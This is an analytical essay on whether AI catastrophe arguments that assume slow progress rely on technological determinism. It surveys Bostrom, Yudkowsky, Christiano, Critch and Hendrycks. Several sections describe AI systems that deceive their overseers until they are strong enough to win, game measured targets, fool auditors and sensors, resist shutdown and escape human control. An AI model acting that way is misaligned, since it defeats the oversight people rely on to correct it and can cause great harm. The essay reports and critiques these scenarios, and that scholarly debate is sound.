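# AI catastrophe arguments that assume slow progress and working institutions: do they escape technological determinism?

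## The charge of technological determinism and the arguments it was made against

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines what happens to society. Historians have argued over it since Karl Marx. Critics now accuse people of technological determinism when they predict that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. These critics usually have in mind a sudden catastrophe, in which a machine quickly surpasses its makers and takes control, and society has little influence on what happens.

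A newer family of arguments looks different because it assumes a slow takeoff, in which AI capabilities rise over years or decades through many steps, with no sudden jump that leaves institutions no time to act. These arguments also assume that firms, governments and voters take part throughout. The predicted outcome is still catastrophe, which seems odd, because regulators, courts and customers would all have time to react to something that threatens everyone. The arguments may show how disaster could happen even with active institutions, or they may rely on determinism at a less visible step.

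Their answer relies on two ordinary processes, delegation and selection. Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle. Selection is the spread of firms, states or ideas that compete better than others, whether or not anyone chose that result. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan. The bank lends faster and more cheaply than banks with human loan officers, so it wins customers, and its rivals copy it or shrink. After some years few people are left in lending, although nobody set out to remove them.

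Alignment is how far a system does what people want, and writers apply the word both to AI systems and to institutions. In the bank example, the lending system is aligned if it approves the loans the bank wants approved, and the bank is aligned if its lending serves the people who depend on it. The bank could therefore have an aligned AI system without being an aligned institution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of the slow arguments, uses the institutional sense to describe the end state they predict, in which institutions have slowly ceased to serve human interests. The best-known argument of this kind concerns gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

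Many slow arguments therefore depend on the second half of the definition of existential catastrophe, which covers losing the ability to shape the future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose that "existential risk" should mean primarily the risk of extinction, because most of the present discussion concerns extinction. That would exclude many slow arguments, since people in those scenarios may stay alive and even live well. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, also object to the broad definitions, because they leave unclear how much of humanity's potential must disappear and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. These questions are easy to answer for extinction but hard for a loss of influence spread over decades, and a defender of a slow argument has to answer them.

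### The fast-takeover argument

The older argument took its familiar shape in two works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

The argument begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements, and so leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) note that each gain would make an AI system better at AI research, but that the easiest gains come first and later ones take more work. They still expected rapid improvement,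 partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. The first AI with human-like research ability could then reach superintelligence, a level far above any human's, before researchers and policy-makers had adequate safety measures ready.

Self-improvement does not have to go that way. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for a range of cases, including some where humans still do almost all the work and others where the gains quickly fizzle out. Someone can think AI will help build AI and still expect a slow takeoff.

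The fast version of the argument depends on speed to give one project power over everybody else. Bostrom calls this power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In an online reading group on his book, which Katja Grace recorded in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast change, especially if it surprised most of the world, would lead to a decisive advantage, but "short of rapid changes" he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If he is right,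 a slow version of the argument loses the decisive advantage and needs some other route to catastrophe.

A powerful machine is harmless if it uses its power as people would wish, so the argument also needs a claim about goals. People find it hard to state exactly what they want. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it gives helpful answers and makes money for the sponsor, but once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, almost any final goal gives an AI reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals, which means resisting anyone who tries to correct it.

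Bostrom uses these ideas to derive what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is too weak to win a conflict, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. It need not hate people to do this. Yudkowsky and colleagues locate the danger in humans' dependence for survival on scarce resources, such as energy, that an AI may use for other purposes.

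Yudkowsky still defends the conclusion in a recent book written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions.

Bostrom's scenario gives society a larger role than critics tend to allow, at least in its early stages. Over years and decades, AI spreads into trains, cars, factories and armies. A driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone kills civilians. After investigations, some people call for tighter regulation and others for better engineering. Accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and everyone draws the reasonable lesson that smarter AI is safer AI. By the time a research group tests a much more general system in a closed environment, industries, national governments and scientific careers all depend on going ahead. The test results look excellent, and the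 group releases the system.

In Bostrom's scenario, people investigate, argue, regulate and test, but none of it helps. The tests make matters worse, because they give the researchers confidence in a system that will turn on them. After the release, rival firms, courts and armies have no effect on the outcome. Bostrom writes that any attempt to stop an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage will fail.

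### What the critics object to

The debate over technological determinism is much older than AI. Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays, takes that remark as the start of the modern debate. According to the same volume, most historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from conclude that they are social products that democracies can control.

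*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) illustrates technological determinism with a common example, the habit of crediting the spread of literacy primarily to the invention of the printing press. Rulers had a large influence on how presses were used. In England the authorities licensed printing until 1695, when Parliament let the licensing law lapse and newspapers multiplied. In Istanbul the first press for Turkish books opened in the 1720s, with the sultan's permission, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. The opponents of determinism are right that nobody could have predicted either history from the technology alone.

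Critics of technological determinism can overstate how freely people choose whether to respond to a technology. Once printing made copies cheap, a government that wanted to control books needed far more licences, inspectors and penalties than it had when books were copied by hand. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares technology to an open door that people may decide to pass through or not. The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out the pressure to adopt a technology when a neighbour has already done so and become better armed.

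Critics of existential risk research make the charge in versions that are hard to reconcile. In a later version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) find "an apparent commitment to technological determinism" in the field's dominant approach. As evidence, their 2021 text cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years but, as they read him, recommends research on aligned AI and not delaying or stopping AI development. Researchers on biological risk, by contrast, are often willing to stop dangerous work. Cremer and Kemp think this difference suggests that the determinism is "prescriptive, not descriptive", meaning that people treat advanced AI as unstoppable because they want it.

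In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find technological determinism in three texts about AI, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms. MIRI wants a global "off switch" to halt the development of superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev call its position deterministic because it treats disaster as virtually certain without that measure, though they note that it leaves a narrow window for political action. They find Andreessen deterministic in his faith in markets, and DAIR in its expectation that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist.

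The charge of determinism is too broad. A forecast that depends on whether people act is not determinist, because the outcome changes with what they do, just as a doctor who warns that an infection will spread without treatment is not a determinist about infections. The narrower objection that remains is that MIRI recognises very few actions that would make a difference. A critic may fairly ask why ordinary regulation, lawsuits or public refusal are not among them.

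### Autonomy, sufficiency and passivity

"Determinism" covers several claims that people can hold separately. Jedlička, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe, defines its strong form as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and also dictates social change. Those are two claims, and the complaint about a passive society adds a third.

- **Autonomy:** technology develops by its own logic.
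- **Sufficiency:** capability alone settles the social outcome.
- **Passivity:** people and institutions do not change the course of events.

Cremer and Kemp mainly object to the assumption of autonomy, that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone decides. The older argument relies on this assumption less than it seems to. In Bostrom's story, AI gets built for social reasons: investors have sunk money into it, governments see it as a matter of security and researchers have given it their careers. He does write that "the outcome is preordained", in a passage listing what a lone pessimist would be up against, but his reason is that too much has been invested to pull back. Yudkowsky and colleagues also point to social causes when they doubt that states could enforce a restrictive treaty, given the competitive advantages of AI, and when they fear an arms race won by whoever is most willing to trade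 safety for speed. The arms race is already a selection argument, in a paper otherwise about sudden change. They reject outright the idea that the outcome is fixed, because trying to intervene would then be pointless. In their account, technology develops by its own logic only after the intelligence explosion, when the machine itself does the research.

The evidence is mixed on whether these arguments treat technology as sufficient to determine the outcome. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of his chapter, warns against the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them, because somebody has to want them. He applies the same reasoning to his own side's argument, saying that an AI able to wipe out humanity is no reason for alarm unless it would also decide to. In his account, capability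 never determines the outcome alone, because the outcome also depends on the AI's goals, which its designers can influence. But once an AI has the wrong goals and a decisive advantage, no feature of society changes the outcome, so a democracy with a free press ends the same way as a military dictatorship.

One of Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy is the argument that because computers will become cheap and AI could do most jobs better than people, people will have nothing to do and will starve or watch television. He objects that the argument omits a step, since the AI would have to decide to do those jobs. An employer's decision to use AI for them would complete the argument just as well, and the motive would then come from people within society who have ordinary reasons for what they do.

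The charge against the older argument is strongest on passivity, if passivity means that what people do leaves the result unchanged. Bostrom's people are active, but they can still be passive in this sense. An author therefore cannot escape the charge merely by adding parliaments, protests and regulators to a scenario. The author has to explain why their actions fail to change the ending, or under what conditions they would change it. Bostrom explains the failure in the years after the turn by overwhelming force, and in the years before it by deception, because the evidence that people rely on is misleading. In a slow takeoff, no single AI project gets far enough ahead for force to be available in the same way, and people have years in which to notice that something is wrong.

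## How attention moved from sudden capability jumps to institutions

In this literature, the idea of a slow catastrophe is as old as the idea of a fast one. Twelve years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted the ways humanity could fail into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden disasters, and a badly programmed superintelligence is one of his examples. In "crunches" human life goes on but never develops much further, and in "shrieks" it develops into something far narrower than it could have been. "Whimpers" are slow disasters in which a civilisation far more advanced than ours arises, then evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have all but disappeared.

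In an appendix, Bostrom explains how a whimper could happen. He imagines a population of machine intelligences and uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers. Both can copy themselves almost instantly, so they evolve much faster than humans. Some spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, activities they value but that earn nothing. Those that put everything into growth get ahead. If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own and only their share of the total shrinks, but if property rights are weaker, the hobbyists eventually die out.

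A government could protect the hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but its society would fall behind societies without the tax. Bostrom therefore thinks the only solution may be a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. He offers this as a "suggestive narrative", not a proof.

This story is a selection argument in which nobody deceives or attacks anyone. Property law and taxes can change how it ends, so Bostrom does not assume that technology alone determines the outcome. But the story takes place in a distant future, among beings that do not exist yet. It also lacks drama, since it describes a group whose share of the wealth slowly shrinks, and Bostrom suspected that people overrate risks that make a good story.

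### The argument over takeoff speed

Interest in slower scenarios grew out of a dispute about how fast AI would improve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to spread over decades, as steam engines and railways had. Yudkowsky expected roughly human-like AI to become superintelligent in a few hours to a few years.

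In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) revived the gradual view by arguing that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy and the military balance. By the time the extremely powerful AI arrives, the world will already have changed a great deal, and the AI's makers will have strong competitors.

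Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year, while a four-year doubling requires about 19%. Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate suggests, and according to the Astral Codex Ten essay he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

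Yudkowsky's main counterexample to smooth progress was human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but far less than a tenth of our technology, so a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at making technology. AI companies do select for usefulness, and if a simple change would make a product ten times better, one of them will probably find it early. His case for smooth progress therefore depends on the social fact that firms search hard for profitable improvements. A critic who accuses gradualists of treating technology as a force with its own logic has to address Christiano's account, in which commercial competition sets the pace.

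Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) also disagreed about institutions. Yudkowsky expected institutions to hold back useful AI but fail to stop the lethal kind. He accepted that weaker systems would come before the dangerous one, but doubted that they would change much. He thought regulators would keep self-driving cars off the roads, and faster vaccine design would achieve little when approval took most of the time. He expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until an AI became capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy, and then everyone would die. Christiano had written that people would probably already be "freaking out" by the time very powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when governments were alarmed but still did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

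The Covid example is a good reason not to assume that alarm leads to sensible action. But institutions did act, with governments closing schools and borders within weeks, so a forecaster has to say which actions they will take and which they will neglect.

The argument about speed remains unsettled. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, but called the question open. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separated two claims that earlier writers had tended to conflate: that very capable AI will appear suddenly, and that explosive change will follow once it exists. Very capable AI could develop gradually and still change the world very quickly afterwards.

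In this debate, "slow" progress can still take only a few years. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might say one month. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The European Union's AI Act took longer than that to go from proposal to entry into force. At this speed, institutions would have time to notice what was happening but might manage only one serious attempt to respond.

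### What people would be doing in the meantime

Once authors stopped assuming a sudden jump in capability, they needed new explanations for several things the jump had explained. Adamczewski lists them in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The jump explained how an AI could gain a decisive advantage and why engineers could not learn to align AI by trial and error, and it made the treacherous turn likely. If progress is gradual, less capable systems should try to deceive people and fail, and everybody will see them do it.

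Adamczewski leaves open why people wouldn't fix the problem while AI is still weak. A reader of the essay suggested that early misalignment might be easy to see but hard to repair, and that a misaligned system could be "aligned enough" to be worth using anyway. This answer is plausible, and it makes the catastrophe depend on owners who know about the fault but keep the system running because it is useful. A defender of the gradual story then has to explain why customers, courts and regulators let them.

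Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, kept misaligned AI as the source of danger but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. They argued that human values would gradually lose their influence as such systems spread through the economy. Christiano developed the idea in a 2019 story of slow failure, and other writers followed with more stories in 2021. In the interview with Filan, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing happens, without ever learning whom to hold accountable. He expected people in this situation not to push back very hard, and his gradual version depends heavily on that prediction about behaviour.

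In *Continuity assumptions* (2022), Kulveit agreed that gradual progress helps with alignment, because researchers can practise on moderately capable systems and notice when the systems start getting better at deception. But he thought it also meant that politics and daily life would become strange well before AI reached its full power, so forecasters could not assume today's institutions would stay as they are. He could imagine a world in which each human-level AI system was almost perfectly aligned and people were still "completely powerless". The catastrophe in that world would come from how the systems and institutions interact, so fixing individual systems would not prevent it.

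Adamczewski cautioned that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. Some concerned misuse of AI, war between great powers or competition that erodes human values, which he thought were rarely existential in scale. He also asked why these risks should apply to AI more than to any other important technology. The newer arguments were easier to defend because they dropped a doubtful premise, but their proponents had not yet supplied much evidence for the premises that replaced it.

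### Pressure from researchers on AI's social effects

Researchers who study the social effects of AI had their own reasons for looking at institutions. They objected to judging an AI system by its abilities alone. A face-recognition system may have the same error rate in a phone and in a police camera, but a mistake by the phone locks its owner out for a few seconds, while a mistake by the camera may get the wrong person jailed. Assessing the system therefore requires knowing who uses it, on whom, and whether anybody can appeal.

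Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) combine several of these complaints. They argue that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, measure performance on particular tasks, but people too readily draw conclusions from them about general intelligence. Benchmarks also assess each model in isolation, although its effects depend on the people and organisations around it. Other critics point to the market power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

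Many of these critics regard existential risk as a distraction from such harms, so they were not asking for better catastrophe arguments. But some of their demands fit the arguments that assume slow progress. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called for attention to structural risk, the danger that arises when AI changes incentives and relations between actors. Atoosa Kasirzadeh later described how smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also emphasize institutions, but they expect institutions to keep AI's effects manageable.

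It is hard to tell how much outside criticism changed the minds of people who already feared an AI takeover. Adamczewski explains the shift mainly through arguments made within the existential-risk community. One reader of his essay thought that minds might not have changed much, and that the community might instead have begun to count as members more of the people who had worried about misuse of AI for years.

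### Whether the older picture gave way

Bareis and colleagues examined what the academic literature assumes. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. After checking the abstracts, they kept 110 papers for closer study, of which 81 met their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81, using a common coding sheet.

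Bareis and colleagues found that the older picture still dominated. Many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to machine consciousness or similar mental states. Papers very commonly estimated when disaster would come and how likely it was. Almost none discussed the economic, material or political conditions that AI development depends on. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing, which they read as a sign of technological determinism. One of the few exceptions compared uncontrolled AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

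The review is good evidence about one part of the literature, but it leaves out blogs and online forums, where the takeoff debate took place. Its search terms also favour papers about machines that escape control. A study of how AI weakens courts or elections would appear only if it also used terms related to extinction or catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical work seems to appear elsewhere. They describe most of their findings with words such as "many" and "almost no" rather than counts, so readers cannot tell how large the majority was. Their search also ended before the best-known argument that assumes slow progress reached an academic audience.

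That argument appeared in a paper Kulveit co-wrote for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this process with the abrupt takeover of earlier scenarios. ICML accepts position papers for the case they make and does not require new experimental results. Its acceptance of this one shows that reviewers considered the argument worth debating, but it does not show that most researchers believe it.

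Governments now hear both kinds of warning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) present *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a synthesis of the scientific evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the safety report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. ASIS International notes that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it is likely enough to worry about.

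The division matters because the slow arguments connect what the report separates. In their account, people lose control of society partly because they lose their jobs and hand over their decisions, even if no machine malfunctions. The evidence in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the early part of that sequence: no effect on overall employment so far, falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and some signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. None of this shows that citizens are losing influence over governments or companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists assessing AI's downstream impact and assessing loss of control as separate research tasks.

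Meanwhile, the argument about sudden jumps has become prominent again. AI companies now use their models for a growing share of AI research, and in 2026 politicians have begun to debate limits on AI that builds better AI. The underlying disagreement is the one Yudkowsky and Christiano had in 2021. Yudkowsky doubts that minds running a million times faster than ours, which could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would need the usual year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Christiano applies his 2018 argument here too. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come first, so the acceleration will be visible as it builds.

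If Yudkowsky is right, the years of gradual change could end abruptly, whatever institutions had been doing. But people under pressure would still make a choice at the start of the process. A laboratory might hand its research to AI to keep up with rivals that have done so, much as the bank replaces its loan officers to compete, and this could lead to the sudden jump that arguments assuming slow progress leave out.

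## Two slow failure stories: proxies that mislead and competition without a culprit

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a slow failure in which AI spreads through the economy before anyone has learned to align it. People get much better at reaching the targets they can measure but lose control over everything else, and training produces some AI systems that gain power for themselves. Christiano expected each problem to make the other worse, and he blamed both on AI systems with the wrong aims. Two years later, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a similar story but blamed competition, and the two then argued about the cause.

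### Getting what you measure

Christiano distinguishes goals that people can easily measure from goals they can't. In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't use that method, because no quick result would settle the question. Machine learning systems improve by trying things and getting feedback, so they make measurable goals much easier to reach. Institutions already favour such goals, and AI strengthens that tendency.

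One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and residents report 6,000 of them. The city puts an AI system in charge of patrols and the reporting website, and trains it to reduce the number of reports. Better patrols might prevent a tenth of the burglaries, which would cut reports to 5,400. Making the reporting form longer and more confusing might deter a third of the people who now report, which would cut reports to 4,000 without preventing any burglaries. Because changing the form reduces reports more, a system rewarded for fewer reports will learn to do that.

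The city can catch this. Somebody notices that insurance claims for burglary have not fallen, and the city starts rewarding the system for how safe residents say they feel. The system then learns that reassuring messages raise that score more easily than patrols do. Each repair depends on someone understanding the system's latest way of raising its score without making residents safer.

Police forces can produce misleading figures without any AI. In 2014 inspectors checked thousands of individual reports and found that forces in England and Wales were failing to record about one in five of the crimes reported to them. The forces had to improve. Christiano accepts that people will make corrections like this for a while. He predicts that the tricks will eventually become too complicated for people to follow, so they will have to hand the checking to AI as well, and that the checking systems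 will also be trained towards something measurable, such as a low number of complaints. By then, he expects, many other systems, each trained towards its own simple target, will work against any large reform.

People in this story do respond. Some join populist movements for reform, but they have only a vague sense of what has gone wrong, and their demands don't address the cause. Some states slow AI down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because incomes are rising and the worst behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may never be a time when most people agree that society has gone off course.

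The prediction that people will lose the ability to check is the least certain step. Insurers, hospitals and newspapers all collect their own evidence about crime, and a system would have to mislead all of them. People could also use AI to explain what other AI systems are doing. Christiano's list of examples already includes a reply to that, the difference between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. A company can easily train a system to give explanations that people accept, but it has no equally simple way to train one to give correct explanations when nobody can check them.

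### Systems that seek influence

Christiano argues that developers may not be able to tell from training results whether an AI system is influence-seeking, meaning that it tends to gain or keep power because doing so helped it succeed in training or use. Such a system would score well in training, since a good score gets it released and trusted with more work. Similarly, a boss can't tell by results alone whether an employee who does excellent work for years likes the job or secretly wants to take over the company.

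Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems like this. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while few goals match what its makers intended. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it "very plausible" that such systems would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

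Influence-seeking systems would be difficult to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get responsibility. Monitoring works only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches, and once people need AI to do the monitoring, the monitors may be seeking influence too. Christiano's scenario is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it involves many systems that companies and governments are already using.

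Some of these systems fail early and visibly. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system resists when officials try to shut it down. People understand the general danger but not its size, and prevention is expensive. Christiano adds that if a society deals promptly with every small failure, it may never have the medium-sized one that would persuade it to pay for prevention.

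The catastrophe comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disables some systems, which disrupts others, and frightened people make things worse. Influence-seeking systems had behaved well because people could replace them, which is no longer possible. Survivors rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would share the world with powerful systems they could not remove. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. They try to respond, but have to work through the same automated institutions.

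This ending requires both hidden influence-seekers and a society with no fallback. Christiano thought that keeping a fallback would take a large and costly effort. Societies sometimes make such efforts, as when hospitals pay for generators they hope never to use. But a generator puts a hospital at little competitive disadvantage, whereas a company that kept a full human staff in reserve would have much higher costs than its rivals.

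### A society that does almost everything right

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), removes two easy explanations for disaster. Society is more competent than Christiano expected it to be, and the AI systems have no secret aims. They keep trying to do what training rewarded, which is to produce results that people will judge to be good. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the target people set.

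AI systems run factories, design weapons and manage investments, and people judge them by results because the details have become too hard to follow. In some early scandals, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

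People respond sensibly to all of this. They penalise systems for fraud discovered later, audit the auditors and install so many cameras that no system could easily fool them all. When criminals start using drones to rob and kidnap, governments introduce rules that trace each attack to somebody and hold them liable. The rules work, although no human understands how. States also sign treaties, which seem to work too. Watchdog systems warn of hidden dangers, and for a time their warnings lead to real changes. Later nobody can tell true warnings from false ones, so people stop listening.

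In the end the machines break into the cameras and other sensors, replace the data with images showing that all is well, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Better sensors would not have protected people for long, because people could improve them only by anticipating new ways to be fooled, and human thought had become far too slow to keep up with the automated economy.

The story directly challenges the idea that good institutions would be enough. Investigation, regulation and treaties all succeed for years, but they eventually fail because they too rely on what the sensors show to measure success. People could have switched the factories off early on, but a country that did so alone would have accepted military defeat, and Christiano assumes the United States and China make no deal.

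Christiano placed the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for how hard alignment would be, how well society would cope and how bad the outcome would be. The events take about three years in the story, but he thought they might take anywhere from three to thirty. He considered the story much less frightening towards the slow end of that range, because people would have time to solve the problem. Anyone who expects AI to develop over several decades should therefore find the story weaker than he did.

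### The production web

Critch published his story shortly before Christiano's, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors and none rules the rest. The story starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

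Highly automated companies close deals faster than companies run by people, and they increasingly trade with each other. Before long, firms in materials, construction, property, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, without human workers or outside suppliers. Critch calls this network the production web.

For some time people do very well. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. The automated firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace payments. Antitrust lawsuits fail because plaintiffs must show that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are dangerous, people depend on them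 for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which the machines need.

Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones follow or lose importance. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that replacing any one participant would not change the outcome.

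Critch's everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is walking in front. Competition has the same effect in the production web, because when one firm slows down, its customers go to a firm that hasn't. Critch adds that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. He therefore wants to change the rules under which firms compete, as well as the aims of individual AI systems.

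The repeated ending is weaker evidence than it looks, because Critch wrote all the versions. The versions illustrate what a robust outcome would be, but they can't establish that a real economy would behave this way. Critch acknowledges research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects differ between industries. Airlines, for instance, have a reason to compete on safety because passengers avoid those with a reputation for crashes. Buyers in the production web have no such reason to switch suppliers, because the harm falls on everyone and arrives late.

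*TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, uses a revised version of the story as an example of "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single group is accountable for the harm. The firms in this version have learned their aims by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. People can also still try to shut the web down at the end, but this brings decades of hardship and perhaps famine at best, and a war with the automated companies at worst.

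Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, and no single program was to blame. People reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible. The crash also shows, however, that institutions can prepare for such failures. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped to stop the fall, and regulators soon introduced trading halts for individual shares. Critch and Russell's comparison with the oil industry suits a slow catastrophe better, because people built that industry and have known about its harms for decades, yet still find it hard to regulate.

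Critch and Russell don't treat the outcome as settled. They want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and they propose an institution that would watch the automated economy as a whole and check whether people could still shut it down.

### Selection among AI systems

Neither story fully explains why AI systems should get worse for people as they spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, offers a general explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for evolution by natural selection:

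- **Variation:** AI systems differ from one another.
- **Retention:** new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what already works.
- **Differential fitness:** some kinds of system spread faster than others.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and the extra options are sometimes profitable. A company will also find it harder to drop a system that runs its payroll and power supply than one it can switch off in a minute, so the system it depends on is more likely to survive.

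Small advantages add up quickly. Suppose half of all AI systems follow the strict rule and half the loose one, and in each round companies make eleven copies of the loose kind for every ten of the strict kind. After ten rounds 72% of systems follow the loose rule, and after fifty rounds more than 99% do. This is why Hendrycks thinks making some AI systems safe is not enough. But if fines made the loose rule slightly less profitable than the strict one, the strict systems would take over just as fast. Selection spreads whichever rule has the advantage, and laws and customers affect which rule that is. Hendrycks accepts part of this, since he says global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

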